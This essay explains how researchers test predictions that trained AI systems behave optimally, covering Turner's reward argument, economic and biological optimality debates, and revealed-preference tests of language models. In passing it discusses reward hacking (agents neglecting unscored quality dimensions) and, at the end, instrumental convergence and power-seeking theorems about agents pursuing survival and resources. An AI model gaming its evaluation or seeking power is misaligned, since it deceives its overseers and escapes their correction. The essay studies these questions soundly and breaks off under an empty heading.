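# Testing Optimality and Equilibrium Predictions about Trained AI Systems

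## How a training signal is turned into a prediction about behaviour

Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers write a procedure that scores what the system does and adjusts its parameters, often many billions of numbers, to improve the score. The score is usually far simpler than the trained system, so researchers often work out which behaviour would score best and expect the system to behave that way. People have used this reasoning to argue that chatbots will flatter the users who rate them, and that competing pricing algorithms will settle at a predictable price.

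Arguments like these yield optimality predictions, which are claims that a trained system will behave as the optimum or equilibrium of its training signal would. How often these claims hold is an empirical question, but testing them takes some care because each one combines several assumptions.

### The basic terms

The training signal is the reward, loss or score by which training adjusts a system. Training adjusts the system to raise a reward, such as points in a game, or to lower a loss, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards, the system acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that came before high rewards more likely. Training changes the system's policy, which is the learned or calculated rule that maps situations to actions or outputs. A policy can include chance,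 such as castling in a particular chess position with a probability of 70%.

An optimum is the policy that scores best on a stated objective among a stated set of policies. The set matters because the best policy that a small network can represent may be much worse than the best policy of any kind. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy scores higher.

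An equilibrium is a state in which no party would gain by changing its behaviour given what the others do, or in which no learning update would change that behaviour. Suppose two learners each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing A, because a learner that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. If the other learner picks B with probability q, choosing B yields 10q on average and choosing A yields 1 − q, so B is better only when q exceeds 1/11. Two learners that both start with a lower probability of choosing B can move to the worse equilibrium and stay there.

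A fixed point is any state that an update rule leaves unchanged. It need not be good in any sense. A policy that never picks a particular action gathers no experience of it, so learning from experience leaves the policy unchanged, regardless of how much reward that action would have earned.

### The four steps

The inference from signal to behaviour runs like this:

1. The researcher writes down the objective.
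2. The researcher derives its optimum (or the equilibrium, if several learners interact).
3. The researcher assumes that training reaches it.
4. The researcher assumes that the system goes on behaving that way in use.

Deriving the optimum is mathematics, so anyone can check it as they would a proof. To predict behaviour, we must also assume that training reaches the optimum and that the behaviour persists. These are called auxiliary assumptions because the prediction needs them in addition to the objective.

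An analyst can derive a prediction from the wrong objective. A designer may want accurate answers while the training code uses a proxy reward, such as a rater's approval, and an optimum derived from the designer's goal will then mispredict what the code produces. The analyst can also leave out terms that the code contains. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (2024) describes how practitioners add bonuses to the reward, for instance for actions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and so optimise a surrogate instead of the original return (the total reward). If a bonus rewards random behaviour, the optimal policy will sometimes choose actions that are worse under the original return.

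An objective can have several optima. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes an agent that gets reward only when it reaches a goal, which happens to be the only red object. A policy of going to the goal and a policy of going to red things get the same reward in training, so the derivation gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Training can also fall short of the optimum. The learner may explore too little to find the best actions, the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or the engineers may run out of budget and stop early.

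Finally, policies that behave alike in training can behave differently in situations unlike those met in training, which researchers call off-distribution. Turner's two policies, for example, diverge if there is a red chair in the room and the goal is somewhere else. Differences in motive can matter in the same way. According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The policy also stops adjusting once training stops, so if the rewards for two actions are swapped the next day, the system keeps choosing the action it favoured before.

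### A worked example

Take about the smallest case in which the prediction can fail. Action A always pays 1 and action B always pays 10. The starting policy picks B once in a million tries, and training lasts 10,000 tries. The optimum is to pick B every time. But the probability that the learner meets B even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of runs the learner sees nothing but 1s and has no experience of B to learn from. It will probably settle on A.

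Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, θ, and picks B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each try, REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, changes θ by the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the action just taken. With a step size of 1, θ rises by 10(1 − p) after B and falls by p after A. At the start p is one in a million, so 10,000 picks of A lower θ by about 0.01 and make B about 1% rarer. But a single pick of B would raise θ by almost 10 and lift p to about 2%, after which the learner would probably pick B again within a hundred tries.

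The expected change in θ per try is 9p(1 − p), which is always positive, so on average training pushes towards the optimum. But almost no individual run looks like the average, which combines a very rare large increase in θ with many tiny decreases.

The prediction would still fail even if chance played no part. If the procedure could apply the average change exactly at each of 10,000 steps, p would rise only from 1.0 to about 1.1 in a million, and reaching even odds would take roughly 111,000 steps. Strictly speaking, A is not a local optimum here, because any increase in p raises the expected reward, 1 + 9p. But the gradient is so small that training ends before p has changed much.

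More tries make the prediction more likely to come true, but only slowly, because under this rule every pick of A makes B a little less likely. The chance of picking B at least once is about 50% after a million tries and reaches 99% after about 99 million. So whether "the system will pick B" comes true depends on the starting policy and the length of training, neither of which is in the objective.

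Theorems that guarantee convergence to the optimum state such a condition explicitly. Lecture slides from MIT give it for tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. The estimates can converge to the true values if the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that learning can correct any bad starting estimate, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the effect of noise fades. For methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the example, *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* reports that neither of two common ways of adding randomness to a policy guarantees enough of it for fast convergence.

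Turner concludes that the convergence theorems do not apply to real-world agents, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. That seems right for a robot on a street. In a board game or simulator, a learner can easily restart after a fatal move, so it can come much closer to meeting the theorems' exploration condition, and the theorems are more informative.

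### Behaving as if, searching, and wanting

"The system maximises reward" can mean three different things, and writers often slide from one to another.

The prediction that a trained system will optimise an objective can be a claim about behaviour, mechanism or what the system wants. The behavioural claim is that, over some range of situations, the system acts as if it maximised the objective. The mechanistic claim is that the system contains a search process that generates options, evaluates them and picks the best. For claims about wanting, Turner offers a behavioural test: a system is a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

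None of these implies the others. Following a printed table of perfect replies for noughts and crosses produces play that looks as if it maximises results, but involves no search. A chess engine searches many positions for a win, but has no tendency to give up a won game to tamper with the scoreboard. Turner adds that a reward optimiser need not contain a search, or even an explicit representation of reward.

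The usual argument that trained systems will want reward is that training selects for high reward and so will produce systems that pursue it. Turner calls this inference invalid and gives evolution as the counterexample. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on genes, including copies carried by relatives) but did not produce creatures that pursue that fitness. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the goal or picking up the trash. On this account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so it strengthens thoughts about reward only if the system was already having them.

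Turner acknowledges that the argument is limited to reinforcement learning without an internal model of the environment. In 2022 Turner had not yet analysed language models that first learn from text and then go through reinforcement learning, now the usual method. One commenter on the essay agreed that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything, but doubted the particular departures from optimality that Turner described, because deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent (repeated small adjustments of the parameters) to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a system can behave as if it maximised reward on its training tasks while having a different goal.

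More recent work tries to make the inference from selection to motive explicit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a procedure for working out which actions a candidate pattern of thought would lead to, then tracing through a causal graph how far those actions lead to the pattern having influence in deployment. Many candidates do well on this test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of similar motivations plausible. Turner's red object example raises the same problem, but with destinations instead of motives. To test whether language models seek reward, experimenters therefore need situations in which the candidate motivations would lead to different actions.

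### The "as if" position and its critics

Economists have argued over the behavioural claim for decades. In the 1930s and 1940s, surveys of businesses cast doubt on the idea that firms try to maximise profits. Milton Friedman replied in a 1953 essay, "The Methodology of Positive Economics", which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* is far more influential than any other work on economic method. Friedman argued that the survey results were irrelevant because a theory should be judged by its predictions about the phenomena it sets out to explain, here market prices and quantities, even if its assumptions are false.

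Friedman's best-known illustration is the expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the mathematical formulas for the paths of the balls. He doesn't need to know them, but he would not be an expert if his shots were not about as good as the formulas would produce. Friedman also expected firms to act as if they were maximising profit, because firms whose habits happen to approximate profit maximisation prosper and the others lose resources, whatever their managers think they are doing. Training is closely analogous, because updates strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, regardless of the computation that produces it. But selection can only act on behaviour that occurs, and B almost never occurs in the worked example.

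Friedman counted the statement of where a formula works as part of the hypothesis, a condition that people who borrow his position tend to omit. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. An "as if" claim about an AI system likewise has to specify which tasks it covers and how much training the system must have had.

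Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the position explicitly to trained AI. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent behaves as if a scored dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unscored one the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is how much the designer cares about that dimension, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. Suppose the designer values two dimensions equally (w = 1), the evaluation scores only the first (r = 1), λ is 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The weights are then 1 and 0.5, so the agent's best split is 80% of its effort on the first dimension and 20% on the second, while the designer would have wanted an equal split.

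Wang and Huang prove that the agent in their model always neglects the unscored dimensions to some extent, and they do not require the agent to literally calculate anything. The proof therefore only derives the optimum. It is still an assumption that a given chatbot behaves like the agent in the model, and that assumption needs to be tested.

The main objection to Friedman comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who compares a theory to a used car in *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007). Even a buyer who cares only about how the car will drive has reason to have a mechanic look under the hood, because a road test is a small sample of the driving to come and the mechanic can learn something about the rest. A theory's assumptions would not matter if people could check all of its predictions, but people use theories where they do not yet know whether the predictions are right. Hausman grants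 that assumptions need only be adequate approximations, and that examining them is less pressing when a theory has a long track record. Examining them matters most after a theory has failed or before people put it to a new use.

Trained systems are normally put to new uses. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (bcmullins, 2020) connects economic methodology to predictive models, where the choice between two kinds of model may depend on how each behaves at unusual inputs. In the example of A and B, inspecting the learning process could be as simple as counting how often the learner tried B.

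Herbert Simon raised a different difficulty in a 1963 comment, also in Hausman's anthology. He wrote that nobody had ever observed whether firms were at the profit-maximising point, and that an outside tester would be no better able than the firm to discover where that point lies. AI researchers can avoid this difficulty in a small enough environment, where they can compute the optimum exactly and compare the trained policy with it, but they still face it when testing a large language model on open-ended work.

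### What evidence can bear on the prediction

Because the claims differ, so do the comparisons that test them.

| What a researcher observes | What it stands against | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The trained policy on its training tasks | The computed optimum | Whether training reached the optimum |
| Behaviour after training on one signal | Behaviour after training on an altered signal | Whether behaviour shifts as the optimum shifts |
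| Behaviour in training situations | Behaviour off-distribution | Whether the behaviour persists, and which of several optima training found |
| Choices under varying prices and budgets | The consistency that maximising a single utility function requires | Whether any objective at all fits the choices |
| Behaviour under evaluation | Behaviour without evaluation | How far the evaluation drives behaviour (λ in Wang and Huang's model) |
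| Computations inside the network | The parts that a search would need | Whether the system searches |
| Choices when reward and task conflict | The choices of a system that cares about the task | Whether the system wants reward |

Comparing choices under varying prices and budgets is a revealed-preference test, which economists devised for consumers. Wang and Huang suggest applying it to how a language model allocates its tokens (the word fragments it produces). A pass would show only that some objective fits the choices, because a system that consistently maximised something unrelated to its training signal would also pass.

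Comparing behaviour with a computed optimum is a much more specific test, but a mismatch doesn't show which of the four steps failed. If the prediction was B and the learner ends on A, the researcher knows that the prediction was false. The researcher needs a further measurement, such as the number of times the learner picked B, to distinguish poor exploration from a mistake about B's reward. Biologists have faced the same problem with animals that depart from a calculated best behaviour.

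## What it takes for an optimality prediction to be falsifiable

When an animal or a trained system departs from its calculated best behaviour, a researcher can always find a different objective under which that behaviour is optimal. For example, if every outcome earns the same reward, no policy does better than any other, so every policy is optimal. The claim that a system is optimising something, without specifying what, therefore rules out no behaviour.

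### Some reward fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent maximises from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to describe every reward for which a given policy is optimal, and found a great many. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

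That rule picks out a reward, but it need not be the reward that produced the behaviour. In the worked example, action A has a reward of 1 and action B has a reward of 10, and the learner usually settles on A because it never tries B. Suppose an observer sees only the finished policy and knows that rewards lie between 0 and 10. A beats B by the most if A's reward is 10 and B's is 0, so the observer would wrongly infer that A has the higher reward.

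The mistake comes from assuming that the learner chose well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

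Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one step: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. So if a learner always picks A, all of these descriptions fit:

- It maximises a reward that favours A.
- It minimises the true reward, which favours B.
- It picks A regardless of the reward.
- It would maximise the true reward if it had ever found out what B pays.

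Observing the learner in other environments could rule out some of these. But a perfect maximiser of one reward and a perfect minimiser of the negative of that reward behave identically in every environment, so observation cannot distinguish them.

Preferring the simplest of these descriptions may not rule out the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a planner and reward together. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are barely longer. One combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. A description that people would find reasonable has to contain more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.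 Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is therefore longer than the absurd ones, but they support this step with qualitative arguments, not a proof. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these cannot come from observation alone.

Engineers are in a better position than an observer who must infer the objective from behavior, because they wrote both the reward and the learning algorithm. They can use these to derive a prediction that could turn out false. The observer's problem returns when someone attributes a goal to the trained system or revises the objective to explain a failed prediction.

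### Conditions for a real test

A forward prediction can still be empty if the researcher leaves enough of it adjustable.

The researcher has to specify the objective before seeing the behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it bins, and after training it parks in a corner. If the researcher adds a term for saving battery power, parking becomes optimal, but a suitable extra term could make any other behaviour optimal too. Adding the term is legitimate if the training code already contained it, or if the researcher then uses the revised objective to predict something new. Publishing a prediction with a date attached, as Turner has done for reward-seeking in language models, makes later revisions easy to spot.

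A falsifiable optimality prediction must also specify the set of possible policies. For example, a robot might have to find the door in each of two rooms that look the same to its camera, with the door on the left in one and on the right in the other. If it can remember its last attempt, it can try left and then right, which takes 1.5 attempts on average across the two rooms. Without memory, its best policy is to flip a coin each time, which takes two attempts on average. A researcher who calculates the optimum over policies with memory will wrongly predict that a robot without memory never repeats a failed attempt. If the researcher doesn't specify the set, they can explain any shortfall by saying that the network couldn't represent a better policy. In the extreme case, they could restrict the set to the observed policy, which would make it optimal by definition.

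An optimality prediction can be falsifiable even if the optimum is not unique, as long as the optimum excludes some possible behavior. If a game program gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no penalty for taking longer, then winning in 20 moves and winning in 200 are equally good. We can predict from this objective that the program will win when it can, but not how long its games will last. If the reward is constant, every behavior is optimal, so no observation could falsify the prediction.

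A prediction should name the learning algorithm and the stage of training. In the worked example, "the learner will pick B" is nearly always false after 10,000 tries and nearly always true after 100 million. A researcher who names no stage can respond to every failure by saying that the learner needed more training. The algorithm matters just as much, since one that starts by trying every action once would discover B within two tries.

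An optimality prediction also needs a stated tolerance. The learner in the worked example picks B with a probability that can approach 1 but never reach it, so a prediction of exactly 1 is bound to fail, while no result would clearly refute a prediction of "roughly optimal" behaviour. The researcher also needs to specify whether the tolerance applies to reward or to behaviour. If A gave a reward of 1 and B gave 1.01, a learner that always chose A would be within 1% of the best possible reward but would make the wrong choice every time.

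Finally, the prediction has to differ from what a rival model predicts. Suppose a researcher predicts that rewarding a chatbot for good user ratings will make it polite, and it is polite. A chatbot that only imitated its training text would also be polite, because much of that text is. The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by comparing the chatbot before and after the reward training, or by training a second copy on ratings from people who prefer bluntness.

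### The dispute over optimality in biology

Biologists argued about most of these conditions long before machine learning researchers had to. "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm", published by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin in 1979, is the best-known attack on optimality reasoning. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a story about what each trait is best for. They said that when one story failed, these biologists replaced it with another of the same kind, without seriously considering that the trait might not be an adaptation. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome mounted on round arches leaves such spaces, but mosaics fill the ones in St Mark's so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces for them.

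One of Gould and Lewontin's cases was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, and counted the returning males' aggressive approaches. The males were most aggressive the first time. This fits the idea that evolution favours driving off rivals while there are still eggs to fertilise. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might instead have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Barash could have separated the two explanations by showing some males the stuffed bird for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not.

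John Maynard Smith had replied to this kind of criticism a year earlier in his review "Optimization Theory in Evolution". He accepted that the search for functional explanations could degenerate into a test of ingenuity. But he argued that biologists who test an optimality model are testing their assumptions about which variants are possible, what selection maximises and how offspring inherit the trait, not whether nature optimises. In a prediction about a trained AI system, the corresponding assumptions are about the set of policies, the objective and the learning algorithm.

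Maynard Smith treats a failed model as a reason to correct one of these assumptions, which is a sensible way to learn about bluebirds. But a model's success is evidence for the general idea that organisms are optimal only if a failure could be evidence against it. Anyone who predicts an untested AI system's behaviour from its reward is relying on the general idea, and so needs evidence for it.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober tried to make adaptationism testable in "Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism" (1994). They distinguished the weak claim that natural selection influenced a trait from the strong claim that selection explains the trait well enough for biologists to ignore everything else. To test the strong claim, a biologist builds a model that includes only selection and checks whether its quantitative prediction matches the data within statistical error. The biologist also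 checks whether individuals behave as the model predicts, because the average can match the prediction even if no individual does. The general thesis of adaptationism is then a claim about how often such models succeed across traits.

Under this standard, the result of a test depends heavily on the tolerance. Geoffrey Parker calculated that a male dung fly would do best by copulating for about 41 minutes, and he observed an average of about 36. The prediction that males stop long before they have fertilised every egg clearly succeeds, but the prediction of 41 minutes succeeds only if measurement error could account for the five-minute gap.

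AI researchers can keep the kind of tally that Orzack and Sober proposed much more easily than biologists can. They know the reward exactly, whereas Parker had to assume that fertilising eggs at the highest rate was a good stand-in for fitness. They can also train the same network a hundred times with different random seeds, while biologists can't rerun the evolution of the dung fly. Gould and Lewontin's warning about by-products still applies, however. Turner's agent heads for red things because the goal happened to be red in training, and this tendency is very like a spandrel, their term for a by-product of selection for something else.

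### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists had a similar argument in 2012 about Bayesian models of the mind, which predict that people's judgements will match those of an ideal reasoner. This reasoner starts with prior beliefs, updates them on the evidence by the rules of probability and gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. In "Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience", Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected that researchers could adjust the priors, the assumptions about the evidence and the losses assigned to errors until the ideal reasoner's answers matched the judgements people had already made. They added that researchers seldom compared these models with non-Bayesian ones, and that non-Bayesian models often fitted equally well.

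A small example shows how much freedom there is. Someone expects a quantity to be near 0 and then sees a noisy reading of 10. If both the prior and the noise follow normal distributions, the best estimate is

10 × v/(v + n),

where v is the variance of the prior and n is the variance of the noise. The best estimate is 5 if the variances are equal, and 9 if v is nine times n. A theorist who can choose v after hearing the answer can therefore call any answer between 0 and 10 optimal. If the theorist measures v and n separately, the model predicts a single number and can be wrong.

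Some Bayesian studies measured the priors separately. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as how much a film will earn in total given its earnings so far, and used real statistics about films as the prior. The median answers were close to the ideal ones for many of the questions. Two years later, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that a crowd could produce similar averages even if each person remembered only a couple of examples and applied a simple rule to them. Fixing the prior had made the Bayesian model testable, but distinguishing it from this alternative requires data on individuals, as Orzack and Sober had recommended for animals, rather than averages.

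Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had confused the Bayesian framework with the models built in it. The framework is a way of constructing models and cannot itself be refuted, but each model makes predictions that can fail. They also denied that the approach depends on people being optimal. Working out the ideal solution to a problem can help explain why people behave as they do, even if people reach their answers by a crude shortcut. Bowers and Davis responded that published papers often did claim that people were close to optimal, and that the approach is much less interesting without that claim.

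The reply seems right about what a framework is for. A researcher can calculate the optimum of a training signal to get ideas about what a system might do, without believing that the system is optimal. But if the optimum is only a source of ideas, each idea needs its own test. Until somebody runs that test, the optimality of a behaviour is very weak evidence that a future system will show it.

### Testing whether any objective fits

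A revealed-preference test checks only whether some utility function fits the choices, so the tester does not have to specify an objective in advance. The function must imply that the chooser would always like a little more of something. This condition rules out the constant utility function, which would fit any set of choices.

Suppose a chooser has 10 to spend on two goods. At prices of (2, 1) it buys the bundle (4, 2), meaning four units of the first good and two of the second. At prices of (1, 2) it buys (2, 4). At the first prices, (2, 4) would have cost only 2×2 + 1×4 = 8, so the chooser could have bought it and spent the remaining 2 on more of either good. If it was maximising a utility function, it must value (4, 2) above (2, 4). At the second prices, (4, 2) would have cost 8, so by the same reasoning it must value (2, 4) above (4, 2). These rankings contradict each other, so no utility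 function that meets the proviso can account for both choices.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checking AI systems against the general condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A chooser who takes bundle x when y was affordable reveals a preference for x over y. A chain of choices can also reveal this preference, for example if the chooser took x when z was affordable and z when y was affordable. GARP requires that if the choices reveal a preference for x over y, x was not cheaper than y when the chooser took y. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them all. Andrews points out that a system that passes therefore cannot fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data.

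Passing GARP does not show which objective a system is maximizing. Suppose training rewarded only the first good, so that the optimum is to take (5, 0) at the first prices and (10, 0) at the second. A system that spends everything on the second good takes (0, 10) and (0, 5). Its choices satisfy GARP but are the opposite of what we would predict from its training signal. The axiom can support an "as if" description like Wang and Huang's, but it cannot show that the objective came from the evaluation.

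Strict GARP allows no violations, but Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) report in *Ever since Ellsberg* that detailed data on an individual person almost always contain some. Economists therefore often use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat also devised. It counts a bundle y as affordable only if y cost at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear, so a chooser with no violations scores 1. In the example, the rejected bundles cost 8 out of 10, so the index is 0.8. One can read this as the chooser wasting up to 20% of its budget through inconsistency.

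### The power of the test

A test has little value if nearly everyone passes, and GARP can be very easy to satisfy. The example has two budget lines that cross at one point. To violate GARP, the chooser must pick a point on each line from the third that lies inside the other budget. Someone who picked points at random would do this one time in nine, and so would pass 89% of the time. If one budget lay entirely inside the other, the lines would not cross and nobody could violate GARP.

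A test with more budgets and more crossings between them is much harder to pass by luck. Researchers usually measure the test's power by simulating choosers who pick at random along each budget line and counting how many violate the axiom, a method due to Stephen Bronars. However, random choice is a weak benchmark. Beating it shows that the choices have some structure, but a simple habit such as always splitting the money equally also satisfies the axiom.

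### Tests on language models

The test has to be adapted for language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory assumes one agent that chooses from explicit budgets, whereas with a language model the prompt has to serve as the budget and the generated text as the bundle. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies related axioms directly to the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. It treats the axioms as restrictions that the model may violate, since nothing in the architecture guarantees them.

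The most direct test used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model that powered ChatGPT in 2023. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the model 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 sets of randomly generated prices. Depending on the version of the task, the goods were risky payments, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each of the four versions 100 times, collecting 10,000 decisions, and gave 347 Americans the same kinds of task. The design had high power to detect random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

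| Domain | GPT runs without a violation, out of 100 | Mean CCEI, GPT | Mean CCEI, people | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version the model was more consistent than people, but the last two columns show its consistency falling when the presentation changed. The standard prompt stated prices as "1 point = X units", and the reworded prompt stated them as "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets were the same, so a chooser that cared only about the goods would have taken the same bundles. But the model became much less consistent, and its purchases of money for itself and a stranger no longer fell as prices rose. Offering eleven bundles from the budget line, instead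 of the whole line, also lowered its scores. People's scores fell too, but by less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that, in an unfamiliar format, the model fell back on phrases that are common in text about sharing, such as an equal split. A simple rule may also explain the good results. When they fitted utility functions to the standard choices, the weight on one of the two payoffs was between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four domains, and the curvature parameter was between 0.466 and 0.520. It would be odd for a chooser to have the same tastes in meat and tomatoes as in present and future money. A rule that ignores the goods and divides the points in proportion to the number of units each point buys would give a weight and a curvature of exactly 0.5. With 12 points and prices of (2, 1), a point buys half a unit of the first good or one unit of the second. The rule therefore allocates 4 points to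 the first and 8 to the second, which gives (2, 8), the bundle that maximises √x + √y. It would pass GARP at any prices without comparing bundles. These results don't establish that GPT-3.5 used this rule, but the near-perfect scores can't exclude it.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) used moral questions instead of goods and found far less consistency. In October 2024, the study put five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, to 39 models. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to choose among 100 sets of answers, with each answer on a scale from 0 to 5. All the sets met a constraint that worked like a budget, so moving one answer in a given direction limited how far the others could move.

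With only 100 options on offer, a consistent chooser's favourite might be missing, which could force a violation. Seror therefore compared each model's score with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the simulations. About two would do so by luck if all 39 were choosing at random, so at least some of the seven were probably choosing consistently. But the test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choice at that level, and several models picked "Option 1" throughout the constrained rounds. The seven that passed had estimated ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale, so a habit of choosing moderate answers could account for much of their consistency.

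Both experiments used models that are now old. Andrews adds that tests with two goods and few budgets may miss inconsistencies that richer problems would expose. Andrews also reports a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Andrews proposes fixing one role within each batch of questions, describing the same problem in several different ways, and counting any GARP violations that result from the changes in wording.

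*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested consistency in another way, with a game in which models chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty to the model, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. The researchers collected 50 answers at each level. According to the abstract, only 5 of 48 combinations of model and scenario (10.4%) showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. (The introduction gives 8.3% for coherence.) The result is weaker evidence against maximisation than it sounds, because the prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points, and a model that did exactly that would choose 3 at every severity and show no trade-off.

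*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) responds to Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utility functions to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes and concluded that larger models have more coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues consider it easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making 100 seven-step ladders. They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model has stable preferences and values what the ladder varies, it should never choose an improved version less often than the version below it.

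Without reasoning (working through the problem before answering), GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the 3,000 comparisons between a ladder and an alternative. With reasoning, it did so in 58.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it, so the larger model was not more coherent here. The standard is strict, because changing one answer out of 20 moves the rate by five percentage points and can turn a pass into a fail. The test also assumes that the tested model agrees with the ladders' ordering of which versions are better. Ajayi and colleagues had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write the ladders, people review them and GPT-5.5 check the order of the steps. A model with consistent but different preferences could fail many of these comparisons while still maximising its own utility function.

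## Proofs about optimal policies and their bearing on trained systems

We can sometimes guess what an agent will pursue without knowing its final goal. For example, a stranger would probably like some money, because money helps with so many projects. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (in 2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (in 2012) applied this reasoning to AI. They argued that surviving and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue both. This claim is known as instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

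Sceptics replied that the argument projects human drives onto machines. To clarify the dispute, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a theorem about what optimal policies have in common. Its lead author, Alexander Turner, later wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*.

### The definition of power

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R assigns each state a number, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy can achieve from state s.

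Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so power stays finite as γ approaches 1.

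Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to a second state and stay there, the current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

### The symmetry argument

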